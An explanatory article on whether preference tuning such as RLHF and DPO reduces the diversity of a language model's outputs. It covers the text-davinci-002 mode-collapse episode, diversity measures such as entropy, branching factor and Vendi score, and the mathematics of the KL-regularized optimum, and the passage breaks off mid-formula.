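# Does preference tuning shrink the range of behaviour a model produces?

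## What preference tuning changes in a model

Preference tuning trains a generative AI model on judgements about which of several outputs is better. Developers apply it late in training, when the model can already write fluent text or draw recognisable images, to make the outputs that people like more common. It is a large part of why chatbots answer questions instead of just continuing the text. Since 2022, users and researchers have complained that tuned models seem to keep giving much the same answer in much the same style, where an untuned model would have given many different ones. Whether preference tuning causes this depends on how a model's "range" is defined and on which part of training had which effect.

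### A model as a probability distribution

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process is called sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could give. Image and video models build their outputs differently, but they also define a distribution and sample from it.

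Suppose a prompt asks for a cat's name, and the model assigns probabilities of 60% to Luna, 30% to Milo and 10% to Biscuit. A hundred samples will contain about ten Biscuits. Users can change the spread without retraining by adjusting a setting called temperature, or T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the three names come out at about 78%, 20% and 2%; at T = 2, they come out at about 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, Luna's probability approaches 100%. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but never the order of the names, while training can change both.

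### The stages of training

A developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token in text, usually on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on post-training. The result is a base model, which continues text whether or not that answers a question. In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Rambling continuations are rare in the tuned model, and some narrowing of this kind is the purpose of tuning.

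In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to imitate example answers. The standard account is OpenAI's description of its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, going through the data 16 times. After one pass the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations held back from training, but OpenAI continued because further passes raised its scores with human raters. OpenAI also chose the final SFT model by its score from a reward model. Preference judgements had therefore already shaped the imitation stage, so the stages are less separate than the diagrams suggest.

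RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts from there. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the name for three processes together: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against that reward model. For the feedback, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, on about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. Training adjusts r so that differences in score match the raters' choices:

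P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 73%; with a three-point lead, it is 95%. Each answer is scored on its own, so its score is the same whether the model gives that answer once in a hundred tries or every time.

In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (PPO, proximal policy optimization, in InstructGPT's case) shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The quantity to maximise is

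average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The reference is normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log of how many times likelier each answer has become than it was under the reference, taken over the answers the model now gives. An answer that has become ten times likelier contributes log 10, about 2.3, and β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to stop the model from over-optimising an imperfect reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also preserves diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. How far it can do so depends on β and on the shape of the objective's optimum.

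The method of Rafailov and colleagues, DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Their algebra shows that the ratio between the model's probability for an answer and the reference's can itself play the part of the reward. Write p for the model in training, q for the reference, w for the preferred answer, l for the rejected one, and σ for the S-shaped function in the reward model's formula above. The loss on each pair is then

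−log σ( β log[p(w)/q(w)] − β log[p(l)/q(l)] )

Each update pushes the probability of w up and that of l down, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster.

Rejection sampling is another, cruder method. The model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the model is then fine-tuned on the best ones by ordinary imitation. Lambert counts this as a form of preference optimisation, though its last step is identical to SFT.

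The "preferences" don't have to come from people either. *Olmo 3* is a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs in Olmo 3's DPO stage used model size in place of a judgement. The preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

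Many recent training recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training loop resembles RLHF, but the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right or a program passes its tests. This is not preference tuning, because the check doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. It matters here because it often follows preference tuning in the same model and also shifts probability, mostly among outputs that already had non-negligible probability under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions in a text where the trained and base models' predictions differed most. Under one training recipe, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices at those positions had a base probability below 1%, and under another almost none did.

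The order SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards describes Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 well, but other models less well. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how quickly recipes have changed. Llama 3 went through six rounds of reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO, with the best models of one round seeding the next. For DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, both from 2026, developers trained ten or more specialist models and then trained one general model to match the specialists' token probabilities. It is hard to say where preference tuning begins or ends in such a pipeline.

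### Impossible, rare, or behind another prompt

The claim that training "shrinks the space" of outputs can mean three different things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Preference tuning hardly ever makes an output strictly impossible, because the function that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Researchers can instead check whether an output appears within a fixed number of tries. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) did this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *The Invisible Leash?* and found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one, where "lost" means not seen at the stated number of samples. Sampling software, however, can make outputs impossible. A common setting, top-p of 0.95, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% at each step and discards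 the rest. If tuning raises one token's probability from 60% to 96%, this setting discards every alternative at that step.

Preference tuning might make some outputs rare, and this is what most studies measure. They usually draw a handful of answers to each prompt from the base model and the tuned model, then compare how much the answers in each batch differ. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. An answer that comes up one time in ten has an 81% chance of appearing in a batch of 16. If it comes up one time in a thousand, the chance is under 2%, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from an answer that has vanished. The low temperature also makes unlikely tokens rarer in the samples. At 0.6, a token with a 10% chance against a single 90% rival drops to about 2.5%. Measurements of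 the probabilities themselves also concern common outputs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) estimates the effective number of plausible next steps from the model's entropy (how evenly it spreads its probability), and reports that tuning concentrates probability sharply near the start of an answer.

Preference tuning might also leave outputs available but make them require a different prompt. A model that names every cat Luna may still offer Biscuit when the user asks for a cat named after food. The subtitle of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes "default collapse" from "the loss of in-context steerability". Default collapse is mostly a nuisance for users who know what to ask for. It is worse for users who wanted to see the options, and worse still if the new prompt no longer works. Tuning can also make outputs easier to reach. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow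 instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to elicit by prompting.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

Much of the early discussion rested on a mistake about one model. In 2022 a pseudonymous author, janus, published a long post of observations on the forum LessWrong about text-davinci-002, a model available through OpenAI's API. Asked whether bugs are real, the model kept producing nearly the same paragraph, saying that there is no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. Asked for a random whole number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. When janus rewrote part of an answer midway and let the model continue, it still often ended with the same sentence. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the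 text became gibberish. janus called this mode collapse, after a familiar fault of an older type of image generator, and attributed it to RLHF in the post's title.

Some of the examples were less extreme than they looked. A reader who reran the question about bugs found that the model put roughly 36% of the probability on the evasive opening and about half on openings that led to a plain yes. janus also found that text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers much more evenly when the prompt imitated a Python session, so changing the prompt could recover some of the missing variety.

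The larger problem was that text-davinci-002 had been labelled an RLHF model. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained it with RLHF. The mistake was understandable, because OpenAI's announcement had presented RLHF as the core technique behind the InstructGPT models and mentioned only in a footnote that the versions on sale used a "similar but slightly different" method. OpenAI then published an index of its models which named the method FeedME, meaning supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF with PPO to train the next model, text-davinci-003, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explained at the time. janus had also compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, but OpenAI had tuned it from code-davinci-002.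 janus suspected this in a footnote to the original post, which added that davinci and code-davinci-002 typically gave very similar random numbers.

This does not quite rule out RLHF as a cause. A commenter on the correction passed on a reply from Jan Leike of OpenAI, who said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF and collapsed, text-davinci-002 may have learned the same behaviour from their outputs, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether this happened.

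A later post on the same forum put several random-number prompts to the base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and argued that RLHF does not cause mode collapse more than other fine-tuning does. The RLHF model did not show the preference for 97, and across the prompts the base model's choices were not consistently more spread out. The post suggested that this is because the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its reference model, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such constraint. But in the InstructGPT recipe the reference is the SFT model, so the penalty would preserve any narrowing that SFT had already caused. The test was also small and measured only the spread of answers over a single number. One critic objected that text-davinci-003 wrote the same sort of cheerful poem whatever the request, and that a model can vary its wording a good deal and still reach the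 same outcome. The post gives some reason to doubt that RLHF narrows a model's range more than other fine-tuning does, but it is poor evidence that RLHF leaves that range unchanged.

The episode still illustrates the difference between "tuned" and "preference-tuned". The model text-davinci-002 was tuned, but by imitation, on data that human ratings had partly selected. "Tuned" covers SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in any combination, while "preference-tuned" is much narrower. Writers still use the terms loosely. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, attributes mode collapse to "RLHF or instruction-tuning". Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of every stage, so it can't show which stage caused the loss of range. To separate the stages, researchers need the intermediate checkpoints.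 OpenAI never released them for these models, but the developers of Olmo 3 did for theirs.

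## How the range of a model's outputs is measured

The most basic measure of range weights each possible answer by its probability. Suppose a user asks what to cook tonight, and a model has three acceptable answers: lentil soup with a probability of 0.5, mushroom risotto with 0.3 and fish tacos with 0.2. The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ p log p = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Raising e to the power 1.03 gives 2.8, the effective number of answers. The model's choice is about as hard to predict as an even choice among 2.8 dishes. If tuning changed the probabilities to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the effective number would fall to about 1.5, although the model could still suggest any of the three.

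Entropy calculated over strings counts two answers as different even when they mean the same thing. If the second answer were "soup, with lentils" instead of risotto, the entropy would still be 1.03, but there would be only two dishes. Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an effective number of about 1.6. Much of the disagreement about tuned models comes from this difference between counting wordings and counting meanings.

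### The branching factor

Real answers often run to hundreds of tokens, and nobody can list them all with their probabilities. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, therefore averaged the entropy over the tokens of an answer and converted the result to an effective number. They call this the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole answer and N is its length in tokens. If every token were an even choice between two options, B would be 2, and there would be 1,024 equally likely ten-token answers. At B = 1.2, the effective number of ten-token answers is only about six.

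Yang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks ranging from exam questions to short stories. They repeated the comparison on other model families. The tuned models' branching factor was lower by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and sometimes by a factor of ten at the start of an answer, where it fell from about 12 to 1.2. The result in *Beyond Surface Alignment* comes from the same work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

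Even in base models, the branching factor usually declines as the answer gets longer, including when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the opening of the text with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and tuned models. Tuning lowers the branching factor throughout the answer and makes it fall faster early on. A base model's branching factor also drops when a tuned model supplies a few of the answer's early words, so Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already had.

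The branching factor depends on how a model's tokenizer splits text, so it is mainly useful for comparing a base model with its own tuned version. It is also an average, so very different models can have the same value. For example, a model that chooses between two tokens at each of two steps has a branching factor of 2, and so does a model that chooses among four tokens at the first step and has only one option at the second.

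Sampling settings also affect the measured range. On science and maths exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was nearly the same for the base version of Llama 3 70B (1.31) and the tuned version (1.28). When Yang and colleagues loosened the settings on the same kind of question, the base model's accuracy fell from 78% to 63.5%, while the tuned model's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The base model had more branches, but many of them led to wrong answers on this task.

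### Comparing a batch of answers

Other measures need only the answers themselves, so researchers can apply them to closed models whose probabilities they can't see.

The oldest of these measures count words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in a batch by the total number of such sequences. The answers "soup with lentils" and "soup with beans" contain four two-word sequences, of which three are different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. An adjusted version, EAD, corrects for the greater repetition in longer texts. Neither version measures whether the words make sense. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) followed a model through pretraining and found exceptionally high lexical diversity at the start, when the model was producing random tokens.

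To compare answers by meaning, researchers use a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings, so the average distance between pairs of answers indicates how much their meanings differ. The result can depend on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distances for the human and machine essays were 0.825 and 0.824 with an embedding model for meaning, but 0.348 and 0.089 with one for style.

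A third approach is to check whether the answers contradict each other. A model trained on natural language inference classifies pairs of answers by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues used this measure alongside EAD, embedding distance and the Vendi score, but left it out for code, where contradiction between two programs means little. It suits questions of fact or opinion better than requests for ideas, since different ideas, such as soup and tacos for dinner, don't necessarily contradict each other.

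The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), is also an effective number. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. The calculation starts with a table of similarities between every pair of the n answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues gives a set of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), it runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when they are all completely dissimilar.

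Suppose ten samples from the dinner model contain soup five times, risotto three times and tacos twice, and the similarity is 1 within a dish and 0 between dishes. The eigenvalues are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the Vendi score is 2.8, the same as before. If the similarity measure treated soup and risotto as the same dish, the score would drop to about 1.6. Real similarity measures give a score between these two, and flaws in the embeddings they use affect the result.

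All these measures give high scores to nonsense if it is varied enough. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes counting variety only among valid outputs. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input, and two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on all of them. The simplest score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts. The paper also uses a version that compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different, so five identical working programs and five broken ones would score 0.56 out of 1 on the paired version and 0.1 on the simple one.

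### When the measures disagree

Guo and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of several models and found that the tuned ones used more varied wording but less varied sentence structures and meanings. Measuring only wording would have suggested that tuning broadens a model's range. In code, however, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models varied their wording and syntax less, with no loss of variety in what the programs did.

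Measures based on contradiction and embedding distance can also give different results. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. Semantic diversity, which is based on embedding distance, was 0.46 after SFT and 0.21 after preference tuning with PPO. Logical diversity, which is based on contradiction, barely changed, from 1.08 to 1.07. This makes sense if all the summaries are faithful to the article, because they would then rarely contradict each other, however similar or different they are.

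Some findings appear to conflict because the studies compare different sets of answers. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) points out that Guo and colleagues compared outputs for different prompts, while a later study of repeated answers to the same prompt found that preference-tuned models varied both wording and meaning less. Both results could be true of one model, which might use a wide vocabulary across topics but give similar answers each time a prompt is repeated.

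The measures are far from interchangeable, though it is unclear how closely they agree in general. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared word counts, embeddings and scores from a language-model judge across 60 combinations of model, task and method. For diversity, the rank correlations between them were only 0.55 to 0.67. The word-based measures were also already close to their maximum when the judge's score was 2 or 3 out of 5, so they barely distinguished moderate variety from high variety.

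Human ratings of diversity don't measure variety alone. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated each set of five stories for quality and diversity. One training method did relatively worse on diversity with the human raters than on the automatic measure, possibly because people give little credit for variety among bad stories. The study's own diversity score matched the human ranking of methods better than embedding distance did.

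Still, the measures often agree. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) had models continue Reddit conversations, and in every pair the tuned model varied less than its base model in both wording and meaning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked eight pairs of base and tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families for stories beginning "Once upon a time". The entropy of the stories' meanings was substantially lower in the tuned models, and larger tuned models varied less than smaller ones in most of the tests. When word-based and meaning-based measures both fall for repeated answers to the same prompt, the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the drop.

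### Longer answers and Canopy Entropy

A single answer can also contain variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) lists a study which found that tuning made separate answers more alike but put more perspectives into each. If a tuned model listed soup, risotto and tacos every time, the distance between its answers would be close to zero, yet every user would see all three options.

Tuned models tend to write longer answers, and length distorts the measures. A longer text reuses more of its words, which lowers distinct-n. An embedding is the same size for a sentence as for an essay, so differences between long texts can get averaged away. In both cases a tuned model may look narrower than it is. The branching factor is a per-token average, so it doesn't account for the extra points at which a longer answer can diverge from others. Forty tokens at a branching factor of 1.5 give about eleven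 million effective answers, compared with about one million for twenty tokens at a branching factor of 2.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, dealt with this by not dividing at all. Their measure, Canopy Entropy, adds up the entropy at every step until the model ends its answer, then averages the total over many answers. They prove that it equals the entropy of the complete answer, including its length:

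CE = H(length) + H(text, given the length)

The exponential of CE is the effective number of complete answers. For the dinner model, CE is again 1.03, no matter how many tokens each suggestion takes.

Researchers tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on maths, coding, sentence completion and story writing, with 100 prompts per task and 100 answers per prompt. The branching factor was lower in the tuned model in all 12 comparisons. Canopy Entropy was lower in 10 and higher in two, both in story writing. It rose by 2% for Qwen, well within the margin of error, and by 29% for Gemma.

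These exceptions mostly disappeared when the settings changed. The main experiment considered only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which cuts off more of a base model's distribution than of a tuned model's. With 5,000 tokens, the only remaining exception was Gemma's, at 4% with a standard error of 7 points. With five worked examples in the prompt, Canopy Entropy fell in all 12 comparisons. Entropy is a logarithm, so the percentages make the falls look smaller than they are. On maths, Qwen's Canopy Entropy fell by 27%, from 55.7 to 40.5 nats, which reduces the effective number of answers by a factor of about four million.

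That factor does not measure how many ideas were lost, and both versions of the test are somewhat unfair to base models. Without examples, the base models often continued the prompt as if it were an unfinished document, adding a short phrase and then stopping. With examples, they often answered and then generated more questions and answers, which inflated their entropy. The base Llama model's entropy on maths rose from 458 nats without examples to 2,413 with them.

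Cheng and colleagues then tested how entropy per token relates to semantic diversity, measured as the embedding distance between answers. They averaged both for each prompt and model, and fitted a regression that controlled for task, prompt, model family and length. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy per token raised semantic diversity by 0.69 on a log-odds scale in base models and by 2.01 in tuned models, nearly three times as much. The effect was larger in tuned models in every check, but the ratio varied widely. It was 5.2 with worked examples in the prompt, and only 1.7 when a language model, rather than embeddings, grouped answers by meaning.

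This refines the claim that tuning narrows models but does not refute it. The slope describes how much semantic diversity rises with uncertainty, so a model can have a steep slope and still produce little diversity. The tuned models started with less uncertainty. The main regression also gave them a lower baseline of semantic diversity at the same level of uncertainty, although this difference was not statistically significant in the 5,000-token version.

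The finding makes it risky to treat a fall in entropy as an equal fall in the number of ideas. Much of a base model's uncertainty is apparently about differences that hardly affect the meaning, such as phrasing, and tuning may remove more of those than of the differences users care about. The steeper slope could also arise because a base model's answers are already so far apart that extra entropy can't separate them much further. The log-odds scale would correct for this only in part. Cheng and colleagues describe their framework as descriptive, not causal, so it can't show which explanation is right.

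### Choosing a number, without sampling

Asking for a random number avoids many of these difficulties. The answers are short, their meanings are obvious and no number is better than another. The tests of text-davinci-002 and its relatives used the same task but relied on samples from a few models. Ansari (2026) calculated the probabilities directly in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. For each number from 1 to N, the method multiplies the probabilities of the number's tokens by the probability that the model stops after them. Without the stopping probability, the result for "1" would include every answer that begins with a 1, such as 17. The method then divides each result by the total for all valid numbers, which leaves out cases where the model writes something else.

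Ansari compared 15 open models of up to 8 billion parameters with their own base models. For numbers from 1 to 30, all 15 tuned models were further from an even spread than their base models. Converting the study's entropy figures into effective numbers gives a median of about 26 for the base models and about 6 for the tuned ones. The pairs differed enormously:

| Model | Effective numbers, base | Effective numbers, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
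|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.4 | 1.2 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 6.5 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.1 | 13.4 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 28.3 | 24.4 | 17 | 17 |

After tuning, Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of over 99.9%, having shown no preference for it before. The favoured number varied between tuned models, however. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs of base and tuned models and fell in five, and Qwen3 1.7B went from favouring 17 to answering 15 in more than 99% of cases. The tuned models were more alike in the numbers they avoided. They almost never chose 1 or 30, which the base models already chose less often than other numbers, and they rarely chose 10 or 20, which the base models did not avoid.

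The sampling software does not explain the narrower range of outputs. At a temperature of 1, applying the common top-p setting of 0.95 moved a median of 3.5% of the probability further from an even spread, while tuning moved between 11% and 83%. Tuning also did more than remove errors, because Ansari counted only valid answers, all of which were equally good.

Some of the gap between the base and tuned models may come from the chat format. The base models saw two worked examples followed by the start of an answer, while the tuned models saw a chat message and a reply that already began with "Answer:". The study also relied mainly on one wording of the request and measured the Qwen3 models with their usual reasoning step switched off. Because the tuned models were finished releases, the results don't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

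## Why the training objective concentrates probability

A model's range could shrink because the training algorithm fails, for example by getting stuck on the first good answer it finds, or because the objective itself favours a narrow model even when the algorithm works. One way to tell is to work out what perfect training would produce. For RLHF with a KL penalty, a short formula gives the answer.

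### The optimum

For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. The RLHF objective is then

J = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into a single sum:

J = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to one, but dividing them by their total, Z, makes them a probability distribution:

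π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* compares this to updating a belief, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. It also notes that training without the KL penalty leads to collapse.

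Suppose the dinner model, with soup at 0.5, risotto at 0.3 and tacos at 0.2, is the reference. The formula gives these results:

| Rewards | β | Soup | Risotto | Tacos | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | any | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Soup 0.1 higher | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 2.1 |
| Soup 0.1 higher | 0.02 | 0.993 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1.05 |
| Tacos 0.1 higher | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
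| Tacos 0.1 higher | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.974 | 1.15 |

With equal rewards, every dish gets the same multiplier and the probabilities stay the same. If soup scores 0.1 higher, its multiplier relative to the others is exp(1), or about 2.7, at β = 0.1, and exp(5), or about 148, at β = 0.02. The objective doesn't always narrow the model. If the extra 0.1 goes to tacos, the rarest dish, moderate training makes the choice slightly more even. But a small enough β concentrates the probability on whichever dish scores highest.

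The KL penalty can't prevent this, because the penalty is limited even for total collapse. A model that always answers soup has a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69, from the reference. The resulting penalty is 0.069 at β = 0.1 and 0.014 at β = 0.02, while the average reward rises by 0.05. So total collapse scores higher on the objective than the unchanged model at β = 0.02, but not at β = 0.1.

A reward gap of 0.1 also represents only a slight preference among raters. Under the reward model's formula, about 52.5% of them would choose soup over either alternative. In general, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. A 60:40 split among raters gives odds of 1.5, which become a factor of about 58 at β = 0.1. Soup would then get 98% of the probability, even though 40% of raters prefer the other dish in each comparison.

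### Collapse without a faulty optimizer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that much of the lost diversity is simply the correct solution to the problem that developers set. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers at the optimum, from which Z cancels:

log[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β

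At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely before tuning. More compute or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to this result.

When the higher-scoring answer starts out rarer, β determines which answer becomes more probable after training. For soup and higher-scoring tacos, the switch comes at β of about 0.11. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a toy model to choose among 100 tokens. Two of the tokens were good options, but the one that scored 1.0 was much rarer under the reference model than the one that scored 0.75. The formula predicted a switch at β of about 0.13, and the trained model switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

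GX-Chen and colleagues also consider equal rewards, which are normal with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. The optimal policy then keeps the reference model's probability ratio between any two correct answers, whatever β is. They count this as collapse if the ratio was lopsided, because they want all high-reward answers to have high probability. But the imbalance was already in the reference model, so training has not narrowed the choice among correct answers. Unequal rewards matter more for preference tuning, because a reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score.

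### Reversing the KL penalty

The KL divergence between two models depends on the order in which they are compared. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(model ‖ reference), which averages over the answers the model now gives, so an answer the model has dropped barely affects it. The forward KL, KL(reference ‖ model), averages over the reference model's answers and becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to any of them. Switching to a forward KL penalty therefore seems like a way to keep a model diverse.

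Some evidence suggests that the reverse KL concentrates probability. In reinforcement learning experiments, *ARMOR* (2026) found that raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL but reduced the forward KL much more slowly. The paper attributes this difference to reasoning paths that the model had dropped. However, the forward KL also rises when training removes wrong answers, so we can't use it to tell how many of the dropped paths were good ones.

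GX-Chen and colleagues derived the optimum for a forward KL penalty as well:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards again leave the ratios unchanged. If soup scores 0.1 higher, its probability is 0.71 at β = 0.1 and 0.91 at β = 0.02, compared with 0.99 at β = 0.02 under the usual penalty. The other dishes still lose probability as β shrinks, but roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially, so the difference between the penalties grows. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also concludes that neither penalty stops a model from settling on one strategy, and finds the forward version vulnerable to excessive rewards.

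The forward KL may still help if a developer chooses a diverse target distribution and trains the model to minimise the forward KL from that target, instead of using the KL to penalise distance from the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to training the model to imitate answers sampled from the target, which rejection sampling roughly approximates. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes such a method, with a target built from a group of sampled answers. The paper attributes collapse to the reverse KL reinforcing the first good answer found, which is a claim about how training proceeds, not about where the optimum lies.

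### Testing the account with MARA

If the objective causes collapse, changing the objective should prevent it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for good answers and picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

R(z) + β log[π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

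The bonus for a rare answer exactly offsets its low reference probability, so at the optimum all good answers are equally likely. If all three dishes pass the threshold at β = 0.1, risotto gets a bonus of 0.05 and tacos 0.09, and each dish ends up with a third of the probability. The drawback is that differences in quality above the threshold have no effect on training.

In the simplest test, the language model Qwen2.5-3B had to answer 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned full reward if the format was right. Across a range of β values, all but one run of ordinary training collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to produce. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers about equally often.

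This result is better evidence for MARA than for the theory behind it. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the theory predicts that the exact optimum keeps their starting ratio. Something in the training process must have widened the gap until one number almost disappeared.

Results on open-ended requests were mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model on real users' prompts, then counted the distinct ideas in ten answers to each test prompt. The starting model averaged 4.0, and models trained with two ordinary algorithms averaged 3.9 and 4.0, so ordinary training barely reduced the count. Models trained with MARA averaged 4.1 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.6 with a forward KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Semantic diversity fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 after training, with or without MARA.

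They also tried MARA on a model that designs drug-like molecules. With MARA, the model found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules on average, but these differences were often within the variation between runs, and the molecules were not clearly more varied in structure.

### How common answers pull ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes. They start with plain reward maximisation, without a KL penalty, and a model that directly picks one of several outcomes. Training adjusts the scores behind the model's probabilities in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The ratio between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

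d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

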